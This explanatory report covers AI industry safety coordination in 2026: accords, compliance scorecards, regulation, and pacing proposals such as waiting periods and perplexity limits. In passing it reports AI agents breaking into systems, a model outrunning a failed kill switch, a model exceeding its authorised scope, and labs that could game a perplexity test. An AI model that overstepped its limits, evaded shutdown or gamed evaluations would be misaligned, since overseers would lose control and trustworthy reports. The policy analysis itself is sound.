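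The accord's main strength is its range of signatories. Meta, Nvidia and xAI accepted the same four layers as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even though Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed a stronger body a few weeks earlier. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step". An agreement that includes the sceptics can establish habits, such as sending audit reports to the board, that would make later rules a smaller change.

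As a standard, though, it is incomplete. It names risks and requires someone to check the controls, but it doesn't specify any tests, thresholds or safeguards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single testing method either. Each company sets its own "minimum internal standards", which are due in January, so all six could meet the deadline with different minimums.

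The dates are also in an awkward order, because each company should hire its auditor a month before it has to have the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably apply. The auditor could use the month to help improve the standards, but might then be reluctant to criticise them. The word "hire" is also a problem, because METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Anthropic could presumably still count METR's team as its external evaluator, since the accord itself refers only to working with one.

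### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting at which governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It contains three groups of promises:

1. **Evaluation.** The signatories will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the findings that aren't sensitive in a standard format and create a public collection of testing methods and results.
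2. **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and install mechanisms for shutting their models down. Governments recognise the need for laws that make clear who answers for large-scale damage.
3. **Warning.** Companies and governments will share information about serious incidents, and governments will give whistleblowers a confidential channel.

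The shutdown promise is the most concrete, and it covers training and internal use as well as public products. Fladgate reports that an automated kill switch failed on 20 September, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A company with that switch could still have claimed to have a shutdown mechanism, so a usable standard would set a maximum time for stopping a model and require regular drills to test the mechanism.

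A common format for results would also be a real advance, because readers can't interpret many of the tests that companies now publish. But the call doesn't give a date for it.

The list of signatories to the Paris call changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Canada's Cohere. It also lists four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one of the ten companies, Japan's Sakana AI. The call remains open to new signatories, which explains the additions but not the omission.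 The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification" among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian text doesn't.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions. The call contains no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. BetaKit adds that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce it. Google's absence is probably less damaging than Meta's, because Google has signed the more demanding European code and Meta has signed neither.

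Australia's planned law would make promises like these compulsory. Companies would have to report incidents, maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and publish a safety framework, or face "significant penalties". But Piper Alderman points out that the government hasn't yet specified the thresholds that would determine which companies and models the law covers.

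### Should every company follow the same standard?

A common standard makes companies' test results comparable. If one lab reports that its model solved 60% of a set of hacking problems and another reports 40%, the difference means little unless both used the same problems, tools and time limits. GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same puzzle games when only the set-up changed.

A common standard can also set a minimum level of safety. A lab that knows its rivals have to run the same two months of tests loses less by running them itself, and can more easily see when a rival has stopped. But the minimum has to be high enough to matter. If a weak standard became the mark of a safe product, a company that did more would pay for the extra work, but customers would see the same certificate on its models as on its rivals'.

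Standards for AI also become outdated quickly. In the invented example, a developer had to add safeguards when its model broke into five of 20 simulated networks. If new models could break into all 20 a year later, the test would no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a far more dangerous one, and safeguards chosen for the first might be useless against the second. Companies that had already spent money on passing the test would have to agree to replace it. As long as each company writes its own policy, one can try an early alert and another a restricted release, and their rivals can copy whatever works.

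Complying also takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $5 million evaluation is 0.05% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 50% for a startup that earns $10 million. Large firms that help write the rules have little reason to make compliance cheaper. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, has called the big American labs a "cartel" and says the dispute is over who writes the guardrails, not whether AI needs them. Cohere signed the Paris call, which supports his claim that he isn't against common rules as such.

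Companies don't have to standardise all five parts at once. Shared definitions of risks and incidents take little effort to develop, are unlikely to become obsolete, and would prevent the confusion over "critical". Common thresholds would also help if they described what a model can do in the real world rather than its score on a particular test. Tests are better kept varied and replaced often, since one test may catch a fault that another misses. A standards body could give each approved test an expiry date, perhaps after a year, so that outdated tests would be replaced unless someone decided to keep them.

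## What makes companies keep their safety promises?

A standard improves safety only if companies follow it. Frontier AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, and several groups of researchers have checked how well the companies kept them.

### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two of them independently answered every question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

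The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes guidance on safety commitments. But its members also build some of the most capable models and probably have larger safety teams, so they might have outscored the other companies even without the Forum.

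The companies did worst at showing that they protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eleven scored zero, and the average was 17%. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but only the abstract's figure of 17% fits the individual scores. The companies did best at labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, partly because those that generate neither got full marks automatically. The eight that generate either averaged 84%.

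A good score doesn't prove that a promise changed what a company did. For example, all 16 companies had described their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them, and that companies publish a report, perhaps six months later, on what they have done.

### The Seoul commitments

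The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Four more companies have since joined, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 that have published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

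Stelling and her co-authors worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, while Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, which is routine in banks and airlines.

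The criteria describe an ideal that the researchers didn't expect any AI company to meet yet. But a framework that combined the best provision any company had written for each criterion would score 54%, so a typical company could triple its score by adopting the best of its rivals' provisions. The third-place result of G42, an Emirati company, needs some caution because SaferAI had helped to write its framework, which the researchers disclose.

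xAI changed its safety framework between the draft of February 2025 and the final version that August. In the draft, it promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but in the final version it said only that it "may" do so. The draft also contained thresholds for hacking ability. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded them, and the final version left them out. xAI had also promised to share its test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually publish them.

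### Nine companies and no grade above C+

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they write. The institute, an American non-profit, gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies, each covering the areas they knew best. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed.

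The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Questionnaires can reveal facts that wouldn't otherwise be public. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that some outside testing finished only after many of its own staff were already using the model.

But the institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and two of its indicators reward companies for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, so a company can raise its grade slightly by agreeing with the institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that several panel members share the institute's concerns. Mistral AI told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That might explain part of Mistral AI's low grade, but the company also hadn't published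 the framework it promised in Seoul.

The rankings depend on what the researchers count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments. The institute also considers research, testing and products, and puts Google DeepMind well ahead.

### What a score can show when compliance is private

Most of these scores depend on what companies choose to disclose. Suppose 60 of 100 companies protect their models well, but only half of those 60 say so. A researcher who relies on public documents will give 30 companies a pass and 70 a zero, although 30 of those 70 have kept their promise. Some of that secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help thieves. The Future of Life Institute didn't try to grade the security of model weights because companies reveal so little about it.

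A low score is good evidence that outsiders can't confirm a promise, but weaker evidence that the company broke it. A high score can also mislead, because Stelling and colleagues gave credit for a written commitment whether or not the company kept it. Changes in a promise's wording over time are more informative. When xAI replaces "immediately" with "may", the new promise is weaker than the old one, although the company's practice could still have improved.

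### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

Some promises contain exceptions. For example, OpenAI can relax its requirements if a rival is less careful, but only if OpenAI stays more protective than the rival and judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. A company that kept them would lose customers to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. The Frontier Model Forum has similarly noted that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

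However, a second model with weak safeguards can still add to the danger. Suppose a rival's model gives an attacker a 10% chance of success. If OpenAI's model offers an independent 10% chance, an attacker who tries both has a 19% chance. OpenAI would have to decide whether that increase was meaningful, and its leaders can override the internal group that advises them on safety. Clauses like this can also let companies loosen their safeguards in response to one another. If one rival stops half of all attempts at misuse, a company that used to stop 95% could stop only 60% and still be "more protective" than the rival, and a third company could then measure itself against both.

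Other companies have conditions like OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models, and Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make an attack possible. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute warned that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom.

### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough, but it removed this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

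Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Defenders of flexible policies also argue that rigid rules can distort a company's judgement, because staff have a reason not to find a danger if finding it would force the company to stop.

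One of the institute's reviewers replied that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic had been the first company to publish such a policy, and its pledge was useful to others because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it was inconvenient. The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause.

Anthropic at least explained the change publicly and at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained edits at xAI and Google DeepMind. The old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival lacked them, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the American government to act.

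A conditional promise can still support cooperation. In the repeated game described earlier, each company had a reason to keep cooperating because the other would cooperate only as long as it did. Each also knew exactly what would make the other stop. Anthropic's rivals, by contrast, can't easily tell how large a lead Anthropic would consider significant, so they don't know what they could do to make a pause more likely.

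### How nuclear operators police each other

Other industries have had decades to learn which safety promises companies keep. Askell and colleagues give two contrasting examples, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Every operator of a U.S. commercial reactor belongs to it. About every two years, an inspection team that includes staff from other operators visits each plant and grades it. INPO shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face peers who know its grade.

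Nuclear operators also face financial pressure to run their plants safely. Their joint insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Under federal law, all reactor owners share the cost of a major accident once the responsible plant's own insurance runs out, and each could owe more than $100 million per reactor. This gives each operator a financial interest in how carefully the others work.

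Peer pressure still needed a regulator's backing. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressured the company's board, and the company's top executives left.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in 1990. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much. Inspections don't catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, and both INPO and the regulator had missed it.

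AI companies would find the system run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) harder to copy. In INPO's early years, most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by showing each other their plants. AI companies compete for the same customers, but they share the nuclear industry's fear that one company's accident could bring strict rules for all of them.

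### Why Responsible Care disappointed

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the main American chemical industry association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to follow it. It had detailed codes of conduct, but at first it had no independent inspections and no real penalties for companies that ignored the codes.

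Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than non-members. They concluded that an industry can't easily regulate itself without explicit sanctions, because some companies will join for the reputation and do little of the work.

Companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, might have differed from other companies in ways that also affected their pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in a study of 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that plants whose owners took part produced about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants whose owners didn't.

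But in a companion study of the same plants, the two researchers found that Responsible Care had reduced accidents by about 69%. The difference may be because an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and makes the news, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours and is easier to overlook. If the same is true of AI, voluntary programmes may do more to prevent dramatic failures, such as agents escaping from tests, than to prevent harms spread thinly over millions of people. The chemical association later began to require independent certification.

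### What FINRA can do to a broker

FINRA, the model for the planned AI standards authority, has the sanctions that Responsible Care lacked. It can fine or expel a firm or ban a person from the industry, and in a typical year it bars or suspends hundreds of people. Expulsion is a serious threat because American law requires most brokers to belong. A lab expelled from a voluntary AI body would be embarrassed, but it could still release its models.

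Even so, FINRA's record is mixed. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) used its data to study American financial advisers and found that about 7% had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. Many who lost their jobs soon found new ones at other firms. FINRA also admitted in 2009 that it had missed chances to uncover a fraud of about $7 billion by the financier Allen Stanford, despite warnings dating back to 2003.

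Courts also limit how much power a private body can have. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. If Congress required AI companies to join a standards body, it would probably have to give a government agency similar oversight of that body.

### Praise, blame and resignations

Askell and colleagues suggest social, economic, legal and AI-specific incentives for keeping high standards. Public rankings are a social incentive. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's questionnaire was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He has an interest in believing this, and the four companies that weakened their promises to pause did so while the institute was grading them.

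Employees may have more influence, because labs compete hard for researchers. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's board set up a safety committee. The committee can now review and reverse management's decisions, and Stelling and colleagues gave it one of the two highest scores for board oversight. The timing suggests that Leike's criticism had some effect, but OpenAI may have planned the committee already.

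Staff don't always push towards caution. In November 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. The board's duty was to the company's mission rather than to its investors, but it gave in within days.

Employees also need to feel safe speaking up. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

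### Insurance, contracts and investors

Insurers could reward careful labs with lower premiums, as the nuclear insurer does. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and two other insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. An insurer that refuses to cover AI at all gives companies no reason to become safer. To base premiums on safety, insurers would first need reliable ways to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and common tests could help with that.

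Large customers can also set conditions, but they don't always ask for more safety. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract for keeping to its limits.

Investors have done little to enforce safety promises. In January 2026 xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, more than it had sought, while its chatbot Grok was causing an international scandal by producing sexualised images of real people. Investors might react differently to an incident that threatened a company's revenue.

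### Access to computing power

AI companies need vast numbers of advanced chips, so Askell and colleagues suggested giving careful companies early access to new hardware. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export rules that would have worked in a similar way, by making it easier to send advanced chips to foreign data centres whose operators met security standards. The Trump administration withdrew the rules in May, just before companies had to comply.

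Those rules rewarded protection against theft and diversion, but a government could use the same method to reward careful testing. This method would work best on companies that buy or rent their chips. Google designs its own, so early access to another company's hardware would be worth less to it.

### What the law requires, and from when

By late 2026 several governments had turned some of the voluntary promises into duties or were planning to:

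| Law | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and frontier developers to report serious incidents. Protects whistleblowers. Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 | Requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
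| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports due within 72 hours. Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Requires frontier developers to be open about safety |
| California's SB 813 | Passed by the legislature; awaiting the governor's decision in September 2026 | Would let the state designate independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks |
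| California's AB 1405 | Passed by the legislature; awaiting the governor's decision in September 2026 | Would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Binds nobody unless Congress passes it |
| Australian AI Standards | Announced on 10 November 2026 | Would require security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reports, with a new regulator to enforce them |

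SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Piper Alderman notes that the Australian government could define a frontier company by computing power, capability or revenue, and that the government hasn't said whether directors could be personally liable.

American and European fines differ greatly in size. Suppose a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a promised test and launching a month early. An American fine of $1 million wouldn't deter it, even if the company was certain to be caught. The European maximum would be $300 million, which would outweigh the gain if the chance of paying it was more than one in six. Lawsuits can also cost more than the American fines. The 2026 index mentions a jury finding of $375 million against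 Meta over children's safety.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation, and a framework full of phrases such as "may consider" is very hard to violate. However, the law requires companies to publish a justification when they substantially change their frameworks, which should make it harder to back away from commitments quietly, as xAI did.

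Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that openness about safety is no longer enough. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois because in 2025 nobody knew exactly which rules would be needed. He now wants AI to be regulated like aircraft, with qualified outsiders testing powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. A company would then have to meet an outside standard, so it would gain nothing by making vague promises.

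The government can already stop a release in some cases. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its launch. But the prospect of such an order encourages companies to be careful only if they know in advance how to avoid one. Amodei wants the power to block releases limited to the four dangers and protected against political favouritism. Those limits would benefit his company as well as its rivals.

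### Does law replace cooperation?

A law can do some of what voluntary agreements try to do. As the payoff example showed, a legal penalty can make cooperation worthwhile where trust alone can't. It also gives a careful company more reason to expect its rivals to be careful, because they face the same penalty.

Laws still depend on much of what companies produce together. A regulator can't enforce a test that nobody has developed, and a legal deadline for reporting accidents doesn't make one lab tell another about a new jailbreak. Lehane says industry standards should complement mandatory rules, not replace them. OpenAI now supports some California bills it had previously declined to endorse, a change he attributes to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

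Under SB 813 and one version of Amodei's proposal, private organisations would assess the models and the government would decide which organisations were qualified. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, and Jack Clark proposed a similar system that year under the name "regulatory markets". Private assessors might adapt faster than a government agency, but the government would have to inspect them and disqualify the careless ones to stop companies from choosing the most lenient.

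A law that only requires companies to keep whatever promises they make may also make weak cooperation permanent, by preserving frameworks with a median score of 18%. A legal minimum would prevent that, and companies could still agree to do more. However, national laws apply to foreign companies only if those companies do business in the country, so an American lab could obey every rule in the table and still fear a foreign rival subject to none of them.

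## Can companies agree to slow down together?

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It requires a company to give up more than any other form of cooperation does. A lab that secretly keeps training through a six-month pause gains six months on its rivals, compared with two weeks for skipping a two-week test. Six months is a large lead in an industry whose leaders are rarely more than a few months apart, and the lab's better models may then speed up its research further.

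Cheating is also hard to detect. An early release is public, but outsiders can't see a model in training, and a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are training a model or answering customers. In the repeated game described earlier, a company got 9 for defecting and its rival noticed after one round, so the company had reason to cooperate if the chance of another round was at least one in six. If it got 14 for defecting and stayed undetected for six rounds, that chance would have to be at least about 90%.

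### Early designs

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that comes close to building human-level AI before it does. The charter gives a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years, and leaves the rest to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI would have to decide for itself that a rival was both ahead and careful, and few companies would be eager to conclude that about a competitor.

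In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. That same year Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two researchers on AI governance, published a more detailed scheme called *Coordinated Pausing*. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
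2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

If one lab found that its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, its rivals would pause work likely to produce the same ability but could continue their other work. A test result would trigger the pause, so companies wouldn't have to choose a date in advance.

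Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, or all use one auditor and promise to pause if any of their models failed its tests. In the fourth version, the law would require both the tests and the pauses. The shared auditor is a clever compromise because it can compare the companies' results without showing any company its rivals' models, but it can act only on the models it knows about.

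### The pauses of 2026

Employees of several frontier AI companies signed an open letter on pacing in July 2026. Within weeks, their employers began pausing some work, though mainly to fix their own problems after that summer's agent break-ins. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model improves through trial and reward. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

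Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. He wanted a slower pace because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like what he called a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how an advanced AI might deceive people. Researchers now had plenty to study, he thought, and even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

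He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order if necessary:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** They confirm that frontier companies are keeping their commitments.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
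3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while allowing for the risk that the other side cheats.

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one form the limits might take. Once a model reached a defined level of capability, its developer would have to show evidence of specific safety properties before going further. Amodei would use the extra time for better day-to-day operations, alignment, testing, and research into what happens inside models.

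Altman and Musk both responded favourably, while Zuckerberg rejected the idea. Anthropic committed only to the first of the three steps, and that step doesn't slow anything down.

Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This was a sacrifice, but cancelling a release doesn't necessarily stop capabilities from growing. As the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published scores in November for GPT-6.2 and for another internal model that did better. OpenAI may have done some of the training for these models before the pause.

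### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November the leaders of both companies separately renewed their calls for tighter controls, and Grande (2026) reports that they pointed to their own pauses as examples. Amodei outlined a law covering risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing.

The speed limit is the most specific of these proposals. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that a company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. The company could still use the model for safety work during the wait, which a qualified agency could extend. The pacing rule would let such an agency block the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers these thresholds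 to caps on computing power, but he doesn't propose figures.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Diario TI adds that dozens of technical staff have switched to safety work, with more than 100 to follow, and that the company has found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei calls the measures experiments, so Anthropic could drop them, as it dropped its earlier pledge to pause.

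The waits may delay superintelligence less than they seem to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay can exceed a single wait because each new generation of AI has to wait. But each wait slows the company little, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are far shorter than the "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

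Olle Häggström, a critic who wants AI development to stop, finds the 14 days almost absurd. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case waiting 14 days for each would total 84 days.

A short wait could still help if a new model is secretly misaligned, because two weeks of tests might expose the problem before the model influences its successor. This depends on the company using the time to test and keeping safety research separate from capability research. The two can be hard to separate, as they were with training on human preferences.

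### OpenAI's limits on intelligence

*People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI itself, also appeared on 30 November. It proposes two principles for shared standards. The first is a limit on how smart AI systems may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve, but OpenAI wants one even for a perfectly aligned system, because people might be unable to control something they couldn't understand. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

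NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend mainly on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. OpenAI thinks models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had similar standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost".

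Both companies want progress to depend on evidence of safety, but they differ on how to measure progress. Amodei would test for particular abilities, while OpenAI would combine tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He also published OpenAI's own scores there, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors where the company stood.

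### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, the inverse of that product, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5.

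Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

The first model scores 1.39 and the second 0.92. Lower is better.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the scores that Pachocki published, along with the abilities he associates with them. The perplexities in the second column assume natural logarithms, as in the formula:

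| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A later model | Answers to long-standing problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Future models | New abilities that OpenAI can't predict |

Pachocki worries most about the last row. He thinks AI could make a rapid series of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027, faster than researchers could improve their monitoring. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it, such as finding a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he did not specify the limit or a date.

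### Could perplexity serve as a limit?

Perplexity's main advantage over ordinary tests is that a lab can estimate it before training a large model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 using much smaller training runs. A company could therefore see that a planned model would probably cross a limit and decide not to build it. Perplexity also still measures improvement after many benchmarks have become too easy. In a post that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural measure for many possible pacing schemes. Another METR employee preferred it to a cap on computing power, because labs keep finding ways to get more from the same number of chips.

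But a score is hard to interpret without knowing what text the model was tested on. OpenAI uses a snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Another lab's model might predict that code badly and still be excellent at biology. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that covers many kinds of text, because how well a model predicts one kind may not show how well it predicts others.

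Labs also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative log probabilities of the tokens add up to 90 for each model. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 120, the first has an average loss of 0.90 per token and the second 0.75. With a lower limit of 0.80, only the second would have to stop. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, but the labs would still have to agree on a text.

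A perplexity limit would also give companies an incentive to cheat by making their models score worse on a test, whereas they normally want a good score. A lab could leave most code out of pretraining, get a poor score on a test made of code, and teach the model to program afterwards. An evaluator would have to examine the training data as well as the score.

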